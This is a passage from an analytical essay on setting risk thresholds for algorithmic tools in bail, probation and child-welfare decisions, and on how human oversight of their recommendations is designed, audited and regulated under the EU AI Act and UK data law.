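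The model also became less reliable. When the developers built it, they estimated that 48.5% of high forecasts would be correct, but only 33.8% were correct in the 2013 data. Recorded violent and sexual offences were rising in Durham at the time, so the model was applying old patterns to a changed population. A threshold that suits the error costs can still lead to bad recommendations if the risk estimates are wrong.

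Errors in the estimated risks matter most near the threshold. In the 1,000-person example, suppose the true risk of the 30% group is 15%. Detaining its 200 members would then cost 170 and releasing them would cost 120, so the recommendation to detain is wrong for the whole group. If the true risk of the 60% group is 45%, the estimate is also off by 15 points, but the recommendation to detain is still right. Calibration checks should therefore concentrate on people close to the threshold, because an average over all defendants may hide errors there.

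*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that, in a later comparison, HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and custody officers' 52.2%. Guessing at random among three categories would be right about a third of the time, so Fair Trials is a little unfair in comparing HART's figure to flipping a coin. But always answering "moderate" would have been right for 48% of the 2013 arrests. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of this tool, because it counts all errors as equally bad, while the developers had deliberately accepted more of one kind to avoid another.

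The force stopped using HART in September 2020, saying it took too many resources to keep the model up to date and meet legal and ethical standards. By then it had produced roughly 3,300 high-risk forecasts. If they were as reliable as those in the 2013 test, about 2,200 of them were for people who would not commit a serious offence within two years.

### Whose costs are they?

One objection to all these calculations is that a month in jail and a broken jaw can't be measured in the same units. The usual answer is that every threshold implies some ratio between the two harms, which is correct but doesn't show that any particular ratio is right. It is more useful to present the outcomes without converting them to a common unit. A court can tell the public that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would prevent 150 harms and jail 250 more harmless people, and ask which they prefer. People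 who can't put a number on either harm may still be able to answer that. The same figures show those who would rather not detain anyone below a 50% risk that keeping this limit would spare the 250 people jail but allow 150 harms that the lower threshold would prevent.

A second difficulty is that the costs fall on different people. Suppose half of the 1,000 defendants come from each of two neighbourhoods, but one neighbourhood supplies three-quarters of each of the three riskier groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the tool recommends detaining 84% of the harmless defendants from that neighbourhood and 20% of those from the other. The total of 450 would be the same if the two neighbourhoods shared the burden equally. The total therefore can't show whether the arrangement is fair, so a court would need to look at each neighbourhood's errors separately.

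The harm from an error also varies from person to person. If needless detention is twice as bad for a parent with sole care of young children, the threshold for that parent is 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, and the tool should recommend releasing such parents in the 30% group. But it would still recommend detaining people without children in the same group, who are no more dangerous. Using a single ratio for everyone would treat people with the same risk alike, but it would ignore a real difference in harm.

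The people who choose the ratio often bear few of the costs. Police chose it in Durham, and probation officials chose it in Philadelphia. Both would face criticism for a murder the tool missed, but neither would lose a job or a home because of a false alarm. If officials feel only a quarter of the cost of needless detention, they will ask for a ratio of 16 where the social costs justify 4. In the 1,000-person example, the higher ratio adds the 10% group to those the tool recommends detaining and raises the social cost to 550, as double counting did.

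In an experiment, 575 Americans chose how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a missed danger. They preferred false alarms to missed dangers, but by smaller ratios than existing tools use. A survey can't simply replace officials' judgement, because the answers depended on the seriousness of the offence and on how comfortable people were with numbers, and because most people who answer such surveys will never be arrested.

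### Limited places and frequent alarms

A threshold based on costs may recommend action for more people than an organisation can handle. If a jail has room for only 300 of the 600 defendants above the threshold, the court minimises the total cost by detaining the whole 60% group and half of the 45% group. That cost is 675 units, compared with 450 if there were room for all 600. An extra place would be worth 1.25 units, the difference between the expected cost of releasing someone with a 45% risk (1.8) and detaining them (0.55). Comparing that value with the price of a place would show whether to expand the jail.

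Raising the threshold to 0.45 and labelling everyone below it "release" would be a mistake, because it would hide the shortage. Judges would think that defendants with a 30% risk were labelled "release" because they were safe enough, when it was only because there was no room for them. The label would also change whenever places became free, even though the defendants' risk had not changed.

Philadelphia began its forecasting work because of limited capacity. The department wanted to match officers' caseloads to the risk each person posed, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*. Ordinary officers supervised 150 to 200 people each, while officers in the special unit for likely murderers supervised fewer than 20. The murder model would have flagged about 1,700 new cases a year, which would have required at least 85 officers at the special unit's caseload.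 Wheeler, in *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?*, notes that returns diminish as an agency moves down its list of scores. In one of his examples, examining the top 1,000 scores is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm. He adds that police action prevents less violence than prison does, which makes it harder to justify targeting many people.

A low threshold also demands more of people's attention. It is reasonable for people to follow a recommendation somewhat less often when a tool gives it more often, because it then conveys less information. In the random-number example, a judge without a penalty overrides 10% of "detain" recommendations when the cut-off is 0.5 and 16% when it is 0.2. False-alarm fatigue is a different problem, in which people who have seen many false alarms may stop examining new warnings, as doctors may do with medication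 alerts, and so ignore the correct ones too.

This can make a higher threshold better than the one calculated from error costs alone. In the 1,000-person example, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the number of "detain" recommendations from 600 to 400. If judges follow every recommendation, the total cost rises from 450 to 550. But if judges would follow all 400 and ignore a random fifth of the 600, the total cost would be 600 at the lower threshold and 550 at the higher one. The total costs are equal when judges ignore about 13% of the 600. Ignoring mainly the recommendations for the 30% group would add less to the total cost, but judges can't identify those defendants from the word "detain" alone.

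## How should human oversight be designed when one error costs more?

Even a well-chosen threshold produces wrong recommendations, and governments usually rely on the people who receive them to catch the errors. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly can't do this. Of the 41 laws, bills and official documents Green examined, twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

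The research Green reviews gives little support to any of these approaches. People often reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. Explanations of a tool's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Part of the difficulty is that an agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction of their own.

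Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Detroit's leaders and the system's vendors had chosen to use it anyway, and Green holds them more responsible than the detective.

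Green therefore proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and then win public approval. If officials trust a tool only when staff override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. This argument is persuasive for a system like Detroit's, but a tool can be as good as its data allow and still miss information that staff have, such as the employers' letters in the bail example. Green's demand for evidence still applies, because staff may use such information badly.

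### When a glitch produced the wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide whether the county should investigate calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although staff can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

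A system fault caused some facts about families to reach the model as zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that staff chose well.

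The staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They had heard the call and could read the county's files, so they may have judged the family on that evidence. When the correct score called for a "mandatory" label, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw. But they didn't ignore the tool altogether, since investigations of such families rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

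The study uses the correct score as its standard, but that score is only a forecast. Investigating a family with a mistaken "mandatory" label was therefore not necessarily an error, especially since most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these staff had learned to do the job without a score. People hired later might rely on it more.

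Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception, and the type of error may explain why. A miscalculated score conflicts with records that staff can read. When a tool correctly puts a defendant's risk at 30%, there is no such conflict, and a judge needs information the tool lacks to improve on the forecast. Few judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study improved on the forecasts. Human review may therefore be much better at catching faulty data than at improving sound predictions, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

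### Which error does each safeguard reduce?

An agency can change how people review recommendations, but most changes that reduce one error can increase the other.

| Design choice | Error it mainly reduces | Possible side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first judgement before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | People cling to their first view and ignore correct advice | Tested in laboratories |
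| A second review only for the costlier direction | The costlier error, such as a missed danger | More of the cheaper error | In use, but its separate effect is unknown |
| Written reasons for following as well as overriding | Careless decisions of both kinds | Lost time and stock phrases | Proposed, with indirect laboratory support |
| Displayed error rates | Following, if people overrate the tool, or ignoring, if they underrate it | People follow more or less often without choosing better cases | Laboratory tests of reliance |
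| Override rights for people with a proven record | Ignoring correct advice | Others must follow advice they know is wrong | Proposed |
| Protection from blame for reasoned overrides | Following wrong advice | Careless overrides | Proposed |

Green considers it promising to have people make a first judgement before seeing the advice, because this improved people's use of advice in experiments. It may also protect them from blame, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. If the software locks the first answer, the agency gets a record of how often advice changes decisions. At a hearing that lasts a few minutes, though, the first answer may be little more than a guess.

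The value of a second review depends on how well the reviewer can tell dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Suppose a second judge checks the 48 releases of defendants with letters, of whom 6 are dangerous. If the judge stops half of the dangerous releases, that saves 3 × 4 = 12 units. Wrongly stopping 10% of the 42 harmless ones loses about 4, so the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 8 units of effort. If the judge wrongly stops 30%, the loss is nearly 13, which is more than the review saves.

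Agencies that ask for written reasons usually ask only when staff override a recommendation. Green lists requiring these reasons, along with supervisors' approval, among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Asking for reasons whether staff agree or override would at least remove the incentive to agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that offers some indirect support, in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. Agencies should ask for a specific fact, because "high risk" could be given as the reason for any detention.

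Reviewers need a separate error rate for each recommendation. In the earlier example with 1,000 defendants and a threshold of 0.2, "detain" is correct 45% of the time and "release" 92.5%, while the tool as a whole is correct 64% of the time. A judge who sees only the overall figure will think "detain" is more reliable than it is, and will demand counter-evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.1 before overriding it, when 3.3 would be enough. The judge will also override "release" too readily.

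A court that gave override rights only to the judges with the best figures over a year or two would mostly be rewarding luck. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, a few judges did better than the algorithm, but such judges are hard to identify because the average gap between the judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 percentage points. If a fifth of a judge's released defendants get into trouble, chance alone will typically move that rate by 2 points among 400 defendants and by 0.9 points among 2,000.

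Partial protection from blame can be enough. With a deviation penalty of 6, the judge detains the defendants with letters, who have a 12.5% risk. Halving the penalty to 3 raises the judge's threshold to exactly 12.5%, so reducing it slightly further would lead the judge to release them. Withholding recommendations in close cases can have a similar effect. To avoid excusing carelessness, an agency could protect only people who recorded a relevant reason before anyone knew the outcome.

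### A form that only one decision requires

Suppose a court, solely to keep good records, makes judges fill in a ten-minute form whenever they release someone against a "detain" recommendation. Each judge feels a fiftieth of the harm from either error. This by itself doesn't distort decisions, because a missed danger still counts four times as much as a needless detention. But the judge feels the whole loss of the ten minutes, worth 0.01 units.

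For a defendant with an employer's letter, detention costs the judge 0.0175 units on average. Release costs 0.01 without the form and 0.02 with it, so the form changes the judge's decision from release to detention. The table shows the outcomes for the 100 defendants under different rules. The judge detains the 52 without letters under every rule.

| Form required for | The 48 with letters | Cost of errors | Forms completed | Total social cost |
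|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither decision | Released | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Release only | Detained | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Both decisions | Released | 52 | 100 | 53 |
| Detention only | Released | 52 | 52 | 52.5 |

If the court requires a form only for release, judges complete none. An official who checks the files might conclude that judges never disagreed with the tool, when the form had stopped them from acting on their disagreement. Requiring a form only for detention does no harm to these defendants, but it raises the judge's threshold for detention from 20% to 30%. In a group with risks between those figures, it would lead to releases that do more harm than detention.

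Allegheny County requires staff to get a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation but not to start one. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the effect of that rule from the effects of the label and the score. Kentucky instead added a step to the stricter choice, requiring judges to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation to release.

Requiring an extra step for only one choice can be reasonable if staff give too little weight to one of the errors. The agency should first check whether its threshold already accounts for the difference in costs. If it does, the extra step counts the same concern twice.

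### How to audit both errors

If an agency reviews only overrides, it can find correct recommendations that staff ignored but not wrong ones that they followed. Suppose staff follow 900 of 1,000 "detain" recommendations and override 100. Reviewers read a random 50 files from each group, without seeing the recommendation, the decision or what happened later, and reach a different decision from staff in 10 files per group. Scaling up these results suggests that staff wrongly followed the tool in 180 cases and wrongly overrode it in 20.

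With a sample of 50, the figure of 180 could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 280, so the agency would want to read more of the followed cases. It should also have two people review some files separately. If they often disagree with each other, a reviewer's disagreement with the original decision is weak evidence of an error. The files must also contain what the staff knew, which is another reason to have staff record why they followed or overrode each recommendation.

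Outcomes can be used to check decisions without relying on reviewers' opinions, but usually for only one of the two possible decisions. This is the less cautious decision in bail, credit, hiring and education, but the cautious one in child welfare, because an investigation reveals something about the family. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, 63% of investigations led neither to new services nor to a link with an existing case. Afterwards, that share was 56%.

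Staff investigated about 45 of every 100 calls in both periods, but apparently needless investigations fell from about 28 to 25 per 100 calls. Investigations of families who were already receiving help or later received it rose from about 17 to 20. If the same number of families needed help in both periods, staff must also have missed about three fewer of them per 100 calls. But this compares two periods, and investigators may have become more willing to open cases over time.

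Randomisation can settle such doubts, but some forms are easier to defend than others. The Dane County and Utah trials withheld advice at random but left every decision to the judge. A bank can make a few test loans. It would be indefensible to jail people at random to see whether they were dangerous, or to deliberately show child-welfare staff false scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study false scores only because a glitch had already produced them.

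### How a trial can change the behaviour it measures

A trial that shows advice in half of the cases may not reveal what would happen if people saw it in all of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge's willingness to follow a tool isn't a fixed trait. They model three influences on it that depend on how researchers set up the trial:

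- the share of cases in which the judge sees advice, since people may ignore a tool that appears only occasionally
- how often the tool flags someone as high-risk, since a judge may have a limited capacity to respond
- how often the judge sees that the tool was wrong

Suppose that always following the tool would raise a judge's detention rate by 30 percentage points. When the two disagree, the judge follows the tool 20% of the time, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of cases with advice. In a trial that shows advice in half of the cases, the judge follows it in 40% of disagreements, and detention rises by 12 points in the cases with advice. If every case came with advice, the judge would follow it in 60% of disagreements, and detention would rise by 18 points. The trial is internally sound but understates the effect of full adoption by a third.

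If frequent warnings wear a judge down, the trial will instead overstate the effect, because showing advice in only half of the cases produces fewer warnings. A result found with one threshold may not hold with another, because changing the threshold also changes the number of warnings.

Raji and Liu tested how much this could matter by running simulations with data from the Dane County trial. In that data, a single judge saw the tool's advice in even-numbered cases. Their simulations replaced that judge with two or three who behaved as the models predict. Depending on how the simulations distributed the advice among the judges, the estimated effect on decisions about non-white women varied by up to a factor of ten, while the effect for white men hardly changed.

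The simulations assume that judges behave this way, so they cannot prove that real ones do. The researchers who ran the trial looked for signs that advice in one case affected decisions in others and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this test only changed the order of the cases, so it could not detect an effect of the overall share, which stayed the same.

A better trial would randomly assign some judges to see the advice in every case, some in half and some in none. Comparing the groups would show whether exposure matters. The trial would need many judges, because with only two or three, a difference between the groups could be due to temperament.

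### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer either builds in the necessary measures or identifies measures for the organisation using the system to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

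- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Article mentions the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of ignoring it when it is right. A person who must be able to override a system also needs a way to tell when they shouldn't. Only the general duties to understand the system and interpret its output help with that.

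Awareness of automation bias does little to help someone who follows advice out of fear. A loan officer who knows that a score is wrong may still refuse the loan if the bank investigates only approvals that end in default. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14 bars the organisation from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This guards against acting on a false match, but nobody has to double-check a decision to ignore a match. National or EU law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. It doesn't apply to bail, credit, hiring or education decisions.

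Those four fields do fall under the Article's general duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assigning students to courses, as well as certain tools for courts and police. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, including courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank or employer could therefore keep an old tool outside the rules indefinitely if its design did not change significantly.

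It is also unclear how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance checks cannot easily do so. Developers who follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but most of those standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

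### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them give their side and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, organisations can automate significant decisions in many more situations than EU law allows, so whether a person gets these safeguards depends mostly on whether there was meaningful human involvement.

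The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the decision. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or finances. A loan officer who reads the whole application but refuses everyone with a poor score might therefore fail the test. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular kinds of decision pass. A similar test applies to police decisions that have adverse effects.

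The intelligence services are subject to a weaker rule, under which their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Since Parliament used the word "meaningful" in the rule for everyone else, a formal power to override is probably not enough for them. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, says that a review must be more than a token gesture, and should be timely and competent.

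The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026, including *What is ADM?* (2026). It warns that organisations may look for human involvement at the wrong point unless they first identify the actual decision. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a manager interviews the other 100, the interviews provide no human oversight of the 900 rejections. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

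Employers often seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as only supporting decisions.

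Counting overrides would be a simple check, and Green notes that earlier ICO guidance treated very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated. But if regulators relied on that figure, an employer could pass by having staff reject some recommendations at random, which would add errors without adding judgement. Locked first judgements and blind reviews of both followed and overridden cases would be harder to fake, because they would show whether staff had looked at the evidence and whether it had ever changed a decision.
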